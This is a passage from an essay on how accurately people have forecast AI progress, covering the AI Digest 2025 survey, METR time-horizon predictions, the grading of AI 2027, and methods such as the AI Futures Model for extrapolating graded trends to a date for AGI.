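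The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked badly for AI benchmarks. The simple rules' success is still a reason to compare any forecast of AI progress with a simple extrapolation before giving the forecaster credit.

The olympiad question asked for a date, like AGI questions, and it resolved within about three years. The organisers set the problems, publish a marking scheme and announce the score needed for gold, so there was little to argue about once AI systems reached it. The trouble with AGI-date questions therefore comes more from the unclear target than from asking for a date.

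### One year ahead

The most complete one-year results come from the survey about 2025 that the AI Futures Project used to compare people with early and late AGI dates. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, ran the survey around the end of 2024. Epoch AI analysed the results and counted 421 respondents, mostly recruited through X and AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

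OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best scores on several benchmarks. For those benchmarks, the table gives the best scores before and after the announcement as starting points.

| Question | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
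| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level | Low | 60% likely | yes, to Medium |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level | Medium | 30% likely | yes, to High |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level | Medium | 40% likely | void |
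| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level | Low | 65% likely | yes, to Medium |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, moderately wrong for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, and 20 points too low for Cybench. On all five benchmarks, it was closer than a forecast of no change. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. When Epoch AI's figures for the five benchmarks are pooled, about 81% of the ranges contained the result, so they were almost perfectly calibrated.

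Forecasters had a recent score and some idea of the trend for each benchmark, and the 100% ceiling on most of the scores makes errors look small. The median respondent expected the SWE-bench Verified score to rise about 16 points from o3's 71.7%, but it rose 9. The forecast was 7 points too high, which means it overestimated the progress by nearly 80%.

The FrontierMath median was also accurate partly by luck. Epoch AI reports that people who answered before o3 gave a median about 30% below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The combined median fell between the two, and its position depended on how many people happened to answer in each period.

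For Cybench, the respondents who explained their forecasts often didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since these might attract unwelcome attention. The forecast was therefore partly about what companies would disclose.

### Missing revenue by half

The forecasts were furthest off on the three companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). Actual revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained it.

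Some of the error came from the survey itself. The $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. We can separate the effect of this outdated figure from the effect of underestimating growth:

30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4) = 1.36 × 1.40

The first factor is the error in the starting figure. The second is the ratio of actual growth, 4.75-fold, to the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast. On a logarithmic scale, each accounts for about half of the miss. With the right starting figure and the same growth rate, respondents would have predicted about $22 billion, still well short of the actual figure.

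Even very good forecasters underestimated revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion. She says in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025. But she made the prediction by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth factor, so the misreading probably made no difference. She overestimated almost every benchmark score, so her errors went against the common belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use.

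Epoch AI suggests that people forecast revenue less accurately partly because they had worse data about it. Revenue also has no ceiling to limit the effect of an error in the forecast growth rate. Anyone forecasting time horizons faces the same difficulty.

Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels weren't impressive either. The three median forecasts that could be scored had Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill, but these named levels didn't turn out to be easier to forecast than test scores.

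The largest of those errors was about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under OpenAI's original framework, a model reached High if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it helped someone with basic training create any such threat. Many respondents argued that models wouldn't come up with anything truly new, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they gave too little thought to whether models could help people with basic training.

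Public concern was the only question where a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the median forecast. Epoch AI suspects that many people just picked a small round number.

### Results that moved

The survey also shows that a clear question can become hard or impossible to grade within a year. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, so that question had no answer. Epoch AI changed the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which increased the error from about 6 points to nearly 13. OSWorld's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so the starting and final scores came from rather different tests.

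The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them, and the median forecast, which nearly matched the result, would then have been too low. For FrontierMath, OpenAI measured the starting score after o3, while Epoch AI measured the final one. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was only 18.7%.

None of this is as serious as the confusion over what counts as AGI, and most of the results would still look reasonable if corrected by a few points. But it means that a difference of one or two points between forecasters is mostly noise.

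### The time horizon in 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. She explained in March that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly under 20 hours, and that she had gone higher because progress might have sped up.

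Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. She now guessed over 100 hours for the kind of software tasks METR uses, if METR could measure that far. METR's new set of tasks gave a more useful measurement in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

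Suppose this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and that the record stays there until the end of December. The pinball loss for the median is half the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so Cotra's median of 24 hours has a loss of 0.5 × 16 = 8. The 20th percentile has a loss of 0.2 × 25 = 5, and the 80th percentile has a loss of zero because it matches the outcome exactly. The average loss is 4.3.

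METR's number could be quite far from the true horizon, though. The table shows how the same forecast would score if the estimate from the new tasks were off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered for the old tasks.

| Forecast | Loss at 17 hours | Loss at 40 hours | Loss at 92 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile, 15 hours | 0.4 | 5.0 | 15.4 |
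| Median, 24 hours | 3.5 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| 80th percentile, 40 hours | 4.6 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Average | 2.8 | 4.3 | 30.3 |

Cotra's question is about what METR will report, so only the published number counts towards her score. Anyone judging whether she understood AI progress has to consider the whole range.

Her January median of 24 hours also looks better than her March guess of 100. With the record at 40 hours, the January median would receive a penalty of 8 and the March guess a penalty of 30. But 2026 isn't over, and Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The two medians would score equally if the record reached 62 hours, and the March guess would score better if it went higher.

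The LEAP panel, which made its forecasts in April and May, was more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the public's median as 3 hours.

The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours implied about 1.2 doublings from the 1.5-hour record when the survey opened, in a little over eight months. That is one doubling every seven months, which was METR's original estimate from March 2025. By the time of the survey, METR had a newer estimate of 131 days, based on progress since 2023. Extrapolating at that rate would have given 5.8 hours, though the panel may have had reasons to expect a slowdown.

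Mythos Preview nearly reached these medians before the survey closed, and at that point the record needed to rise by only 13% to pass the superforecasters' median. It is harder to estimate how far above the forecasts the year will end. METR says its 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, but the gap between them differs from model to model. The 80% horizon was about a twelfth of the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 and at most a fifth for Mythos Preview. At those ratios, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon between 3 and 8 hours. The panel's medians were probably too low, but perhaps not by much.

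Other forecasts were several years too slow for a different kind of time horizon, the length of task that models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to predict that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, although the model is close to saturating the tasks.

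### An index, a party and a wedding

Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has held up better. The top score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly on that trend. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. According to Hong, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index by November.

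A forecast of the overall index can be accurate even when forecasts of the abilities behind it are not. Cotra expected the best model to score about 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of the year, and less on the much harder fourth tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on a revised version of the fourth tier. Mathematical ability improved far more than she expected, while the overall index stayed close to her forecast.

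Cotra also described ten tasks in words. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier ones by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed all ten with help from two AI models.

AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks by then. One had finished a Pokémon game, and several had solved every problem at the 2026 olympiad. They had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. Cotra thought a coherent four-minute video was on track for the end of the year. It was unclear whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party. One of the AI judges thought this had probably happened without anyone publishing it, while the other thought it hadn't happened.

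AI had still not done four of the five harder tasks, including organising a wedding for 100 guests. The fifth was to write a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI had proved many new results by August, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper by itself. She considers the forecast beaten "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

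Overall, she estimates that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. Her descriptions are more vivid than an index score, but when she judged them carefully several months later, she still couldn't tell whether some had been met.

AI Digest is running its survey again for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up people's work). Entries closed on January 25, as the AI Futures Project announced, and the questions run to the end of the year. One is about METR's doubling time. Manifold has a market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, and one snapshot of its odds has a median of about 3.9 months, close to METR's November figure of 3.6.

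The question may not resolve at 3.6, because the survey has its own method for fitting the trend and will use a new set of METR tasks only if the set is a "clear successor" with tasks of comparable difficulty at the same length. METR's November tasks include more open-ended work, so the organisers will have to decide whether they qualify.

### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story about progress in AI up to the end of 2027, when AI reaches superintelligence. Its many dated numbers make it a large collection of graded forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the story, compare its predictions for the first year with what happened. They express each result as a pace, where 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast.

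For example, the story had a leading AI company valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so the pace was about a third as fast as in the story. The story also had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, while the best real score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.

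In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. In July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was 75%. The estimate depends on how they combine the results. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explain why they prefer the lower figures and have published their data, which is helpful because they are grading their own predictions.

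Their result for METR's 80% time horizon depends heavily on which prediction is graded. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Grading the published curve seems fairer, since it was the only one most readers had seen. The typical run is more relevant to whether the model's assumptions were reasonable.

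Other measures of the same scenario's accuracy give very different results. Naam calculates that its 80% time horizons are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their own research work. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets as several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Lifland and Kokotajlo had found in February that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario predicted, partly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup.

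A pace of 65% or 75% averages revenue that was ahead of schedule with coding scores that had barely moved. The scenario was much more useful than a single date would have been for finding out which of its authors' expectations were wrong.

### Is the comparison with AGI dates fair?

Graded forecasts look accurate compared with AGI dates partly because people made most of them only a year ahead. AI Digest's respondents came close on benchmarks over one year, while the XPT's participants were far off over three years. The two groups were made up of different people and answered different questions, so the time span may not explain all of the difference, but errors in a growth rate compound. If one person expects time horizons to double every 7 months and another expects them to double every 3.6 months, their forecasts differ by a factor of 3 after one year and more than 270 after five.

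An AGI date would also look accurate if we checked it only one year ahead. In July 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by December 28. It had not arrived by then, so the forecast, scored as a yes-or-no question, gets a Brier score of 0.06 (lower is better), far better than the 0.26 for OpenAI's risk levels. This doesn't show that the Metaculus crowd was more skilled, because someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 0% would have scored even better.

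The XPT allows a closer comparison, because the same groups forecast a date and several scores over the same three years. Superforecasters gave the three benchmark results an average probability of 12%, and experts gave them 30%. For olympiad gold by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups did worse on the date, as we'd expect if dates are harder to forecast. But there was only one date, and it concerned mathematics, where AI has repeatedly surprised people. If the institute had asked for a score at the 2025 olympiad instead, the forecasts might have been just as bad.

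The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on who made them. Most of AI Digest's respondents had found the survey through a newsletter about AI progress, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. That outlook suited a year of rapid progress. The XPT's superforecasters had earned their title on questions mostly about other subjects, and they were more pessimistic about AI progress. If the two groups had swapped surveys, the one-year record might look worse and the three-year record better.

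A forecaster's rank in a survey can depend as much on when they answered as on their skill. Of the 413 people AI Digest ranked, 275 answered after OpenAI announced o3. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 who answered before that announcement.

The benchmark results aren't independent either, since Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five tests tend to rise together. If n results all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

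n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the forecasting errors on five benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, the five count as about 1.7 independent benchmarks. The true correlation is unknown, but it can't be extremely high, because the median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench.

Even an excellent record on short-term forecasts might not carry over to AGI. AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmark scores about equally accurately whether they expected human-level AI by 2030 or later. Those who expected it sooner did tend to predict higher scores, but someone can expect fast progress on tests and still give a late date for AGI because they think test scores are a poor guide to performance in real work. That person could agree about every benchmark for years with someone who expects AGI soon.

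A similar comparison in the XPT found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The institute will then be able to compare the same people's three-year and eight-year forecasts.

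## Can a date for AGI be worked out from a graded trend?

Some forecasters don't wait for an AGI date to resolve and instead try to calculate it from a graded trend. Suppose a measure of ability doubles at regular intervals, and AGI arrives when the measure reaches a known target. The logarithm below counts the doublings still to come:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present value)

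If the 50% time horizon is now 40 hours, or one working week, reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would require a 50-fold increase, or 5.64 doublings. That would take about 20 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 40 months at its original doubling time of seven months. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, would take about 26 months at the faster rate and 51 at the slower one.

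The longest of these waits is about 2.5 times the shortest, and we can split that ratio into two parts:

2.49 = (7 ÷ 3.6) × (7.23 ÷ 5.64) = 1.94 × 1.28

Part of the spread comes from uncertainty about the trend, and the rest comes from uncertainty about the target. On a logarithmic scale, uncertainty about the trend accounts for 73% of the spread.

But a factor of three is a very narrow range for the target. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), wonders whether automating a company's coding would require a horizon of one month (167 working hours) or 100 years (200,000 working hours). Starting from 40 hours again, those targets are 2.1 and 12.3 doublings away. With this wider range, the target accounts for 73% of the spread.

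The date also depends on the success rate required. Forecasters often set their targets at 80% success, and a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours might have an 80% horizon of only 3 to 8 hours. Starting from the 80% horizon adds another 8 to 13 months, even at the faster rate.

### Will the trend last?

Most of the uncertainty about the doubling time comes from the choice of which years to extrapolate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's 95% intervals for version 1.1 of its tasks, which are 107 to 161 days since 2023 and 162 to 223 days for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. A 2,000-hour horizon would be 20 to 30 months away under the first interval and 30 to 41 months away under the second.

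*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a line to each period and extends both lines to a working day, week, month and year. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different samples of AI models to get a range of dates. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. The paper presents the dates as extrapolations, not as forecasts of when AI will replace software products. Extrapolation has worked reasonably well for Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. But extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out.

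A plateau could come from a shortage of computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that horizons and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute also improves algorithms, so the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, they found that a one-month horizon at 80% success could arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

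That delay depends on whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that algorithms contribute 46% of horizon growth and compute 54%. If compute growth halves but algorithms keep improving at the old rate, horizon growth falls to 46% + 27% = 73% of its former rate, and a 3.6-month doubling time becomes 4.9 months. If algorithmic progress also halves, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, the doubling time becomes 7.2 months. A 2,000-hour horizon is then 28 months away in the first case and 41 in the second.

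The fast trend might also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes it to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing once it takes up much of their computing budget. The post predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown so far, although METR measured it on new tasks. If the slowdown came a year from now, a 2,000-hour horizon would be about 28 months away.

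### How the AI Futures Model gets from hours to a date

The best-known attempt to do this in detail is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. Its first milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI system so useful that a company trying to build AGI would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model measures progress in *effective compute*, the amount of training compute that companies would need to match a system's performance using present-day methods. A better algorithm therefore counts as extra compute. The calculation has three main steps:

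1. Convert METR's trend in horizons over time into a trend in horizons against effective compute.
2. Extend that trend until the horizon reaches the forecaster's target, and read off the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires.
3. Simulate how soon a company will have that much effective compute, given its chips, its researchers and the help it gets from AI.

The simple formula leaves out the third step. Growth in chips and staff may slow, which would delay the date. But AI can automate some coding tasks well before it can automate all of them, which speeds up the research that leads to an Automated Coder. The model limits that speedup because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, however fast they write the code.

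These choices can matter more than new data. The project's April 2025 model put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028, and its December model put it around 2032. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and says this affected its authors' views more than new evidence since April did.

The target horizon was mostly a matter of judgment. Kokotajlo used three years, while Eli Lifland had made a case for about 130. One reader thought both were far longer than AI would need to automate most coding, and one of the developers agreed about the 130-year figure. The reader also asked whether a three-year horizon means that AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it needs less feedback than a person would. Another commenter defended a very long target as an allowance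 for what experienced staff know but nobody has written down.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo had cut the target from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. He had also lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, after METR revised its tasks and tested new models. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, so the simple formula gives 12.6 doublings × 5.5 months = 69 months with the old numbers and 11 × 4 = 44 months with the new ones. About 9 of the 25 months' difference come from the new target and 16 from the faster trend. Kokotajlo's median date moved by only about a year and a half, because the model doesn't assume a constant doubling time.

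About a third of the shift in this simple calculation therefore comes from Kokotajlo changing his mind about how much ability is enough. That change may well have been reasonable, but he could not have derived the choice of one year from any measurement of a time horizon.

### Does each doubling get easier?

Kokotajlo thinks there is a reason to expect the horizon of AI systems to grow faster than exponentially. On what he calls the natural interpretation, an AI system has a horizon of X if you'd do better to hire a person for coding tasks much longer than X and to use the AI for much shorter ones. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon. If such an AI will exist one day, the horizon must become infinite by that day, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity.

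One way for that to happen is for each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one, then n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

When r is less than 1, even infinitely many doublings take a total of D ÷ (1 − r) months. The table gives the wait in months, starting from a 40-hour horizon.

| Target | Constant, 7 months | Constant, 3.6 months | 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter |
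|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 years (6,000 hours) | 51 | 26 | 19 |
| 100 years (200,000 hours) | 86 | 44 | 26 |
| any length | never | never | 36 |

The target matters much less in the last column, where even an infinite horizon comes only 20 months after a one-year horizon. So people who expect faster-than-exponential growth don't need a precise target, but they have to guess r instead, and small changes in r move the date a lot. The AI Futures Model has a similar parameter, and when one of its developers set it to 0.99, the forecast for the Automated Coder was January 2040. With Kokotajlo's other settings from December 2025, a pure exponential gave 2034, five years later than his usual version. A pure exponential with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

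Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives three reasons to doubt that growth becomes much faster than exponential before AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% success. First, an exponential still fitted the data well. Second, people seem to need different skills for a task of several months than for one of a day or a week, but the same skills for one of several years, so full generality may begin at a few months. Third, AI will probably reach full generality at a longer horizon than people do. The post gave a 10% to 15% chance that faster-than-exponential growth would halve the doubling time from the 170 days it expected, and put Kokotajlo's estimate of that chance at about 35%.

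METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than 170 days but still more than half as long. It also doesn't show what caused the speedup. Kokotajlo himself was reluctant to count the faster progress since 2024 as evidence that doublings get easier, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where doublings shouldn't get easier. He thought the growth of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause.

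Some of the bend could come from the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was unusually easy for AI, and leading models crossed that stretch after 2023, when the trend seemed to speed up. There could be another easy stretch between a month and a year, or a very hard one. Nobody can tell until METR has enough tasks of that length.

If full generality begins at a few months, a finite horizon could be enough for full automation, because an AI that can manage a six-month project could manage a ten-year one by the same methods. Redwood Research's post stopped extrapolating at a one-month horizon with 80% success, which it forecast in about four years. It then allowed about two more years for AI to automate research engineering, and another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. This avoids having to define a 100-year task,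 but the two-year figure is as much a judgment as the 100-year one was.

### Uplift and revenue as replacements

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had similar doubts about their own model's method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that they didn't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They also wrote that people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend, which can change the date enormously. So they added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

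Their favourite uses coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1, which is the extra speed. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

This gives May 2028. The choice of target affects the date much less than it does with time horizons. Using the full model's median uplift of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months.

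However, nobody knows the present uplift very well. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. With the other two numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 puts the Automated Coder 44 months away, and 4 puts it 13 months away. Uplift has a much clearer target than a time horizon does, but its present value is less well measured.

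The doubling time is also uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. This estimate was raised to 3.5 months because the latest model was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then used 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

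The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method extends that relationship and uses a guess of how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

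The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found surprising and somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method, but the same three people guessed the parameters for all of them. They acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

| Forecaster | Median at the start of 2026 | Median in April | Median in August | 10th to 90th percentile in August |
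|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

These are the three forecasters' overall views, after they adjusted the model's output for things it leaves out. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland's range covers more than 43 years, even though all three use the same model and data.

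The August dates also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A Metaculus question doesn't make that assumption, so someone who expects governments to intervene should give it a later date. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for a more advanced milestone to 2027, after an acceleration that had less than a 4% chance under their model.

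### From benchmarks to jobs

An Automated Coder isn't AGI, and some researchers doubt that test scores can be used to predict when work in general will be automated. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) asked, "which trend do we extrapolate?" Erdil argued that no benchmark measured whether AI could do remote work, and that extrapolating the trend in labour's share of the US economy would put automation a century or more away. Erdil suspected that people who predicted early dates were extrapolating how impressive AI seemed, without knowing how impressive it would have to be to do most remote jobs.

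Erdil preferred to extrapolate revenue towards the total wages for work that people can do from home, which are about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. If revenue at Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. The exact target makes fairly little difference, since using $30 trillion instead adds only about seven months if revenue doubles every year. The shape of the trend is much less certain. Nvidia's revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach the target. Erdil expected growth to slow by about 30% with each doubling, and gave a median of about 20 years.

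Extrapolating from current abilities can also make dates too late. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil argued that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do had no entry for programming, mathematics or image generation, so nobody could have extended a trend in any of them.

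Others also separate success on tasks from job loss. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher estimates when AI will complete several of their own work tasks well enough to use, but warns that this isn't a forecast of losing the job by early 2029. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says that current models lack basic learning abilities and that it's a mistake to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Yet Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, so someone can accept Erdil's point about benchmarks and still expect an early date.

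The main reply to Erdil is that AI could automate AI research before it automates ordinary jobs. Better AI systems could then improve the next ones, even with a fixed supply of chips, and the remaining weaknesses might disappear quickly. Kokotajlo makes this argument in the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil had already argued against it in 2025, saying that a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work and that AI research needs experiments and data as well as thinking. In the debate, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

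A second reply is that revenue can also give early dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimated that the leading AI companies had annual revenue of about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The paper gives this only some weight, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually slowed. Erdil's median has moved somewhat earlier, from about 2045 for remote work to 2040 for full automation.

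### The missing half of the calculation

If we don't know which level counts as AGI, the identity between dates and levels needs an extra term. Let x be a possible target and X(t) the best level AI has reached by time t. If a forecaster's doubts about the target are independent of how fast AI improves, then

P(AGI by t) = Σ P(target is x) × P(X(t) ≥ x)

A graded forecast gives the chance that a trend will reach a certain level by a certain date, but not the chance that this level is enough for AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the time horizon will reach 2,000 hours by the end of 2028 and a 4% chance that it will reach 200,000. If the forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to require either level, the chance of AGI by then is 32%. If the forecaster is 80% sure that 2,000 hours is enough, and otherwise expects AGI to require 200,000, the chance is 49%, even though the forecast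 of the trend is the same.

With graded forecasts, most of the difficulty of dating AGI therefore lies in choosing the target. That is still an improvement, because new measurements can correct the estimate of the trend, and two people with different dates can find out whether they disagree about the trend or the target. But if one of them has a target of 2,000 hours and the other 200,000, they could agree about every result METR publishes for the next 20 months and still expect AGI two years apart.

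## Do smooth scales hide the thresholds that matter?

People argue about whether AGI needs a 2,000-hour horizon or a 200,000-hour one because they expect something important to change at that point. A graded forecast can be right about the trend without showing where that point is. A score might rise by a few points a year while the AI's practical effect goes from almost nothing to very large. This can happen in at least three ways: errors compound, people still do part of the work, and averages hide uneven abilities.

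### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a job has n steps, an AI system gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing the job is

pⁿ

On a 20-step job, a system that is 95% reliable at each step succeeds 36% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds 82% of the time. A chart of reliability per step would show a rise of only 4 points. That rise matters to someone deciding whether to delegate the job, because the system goes from usually failing to usually succeeding.

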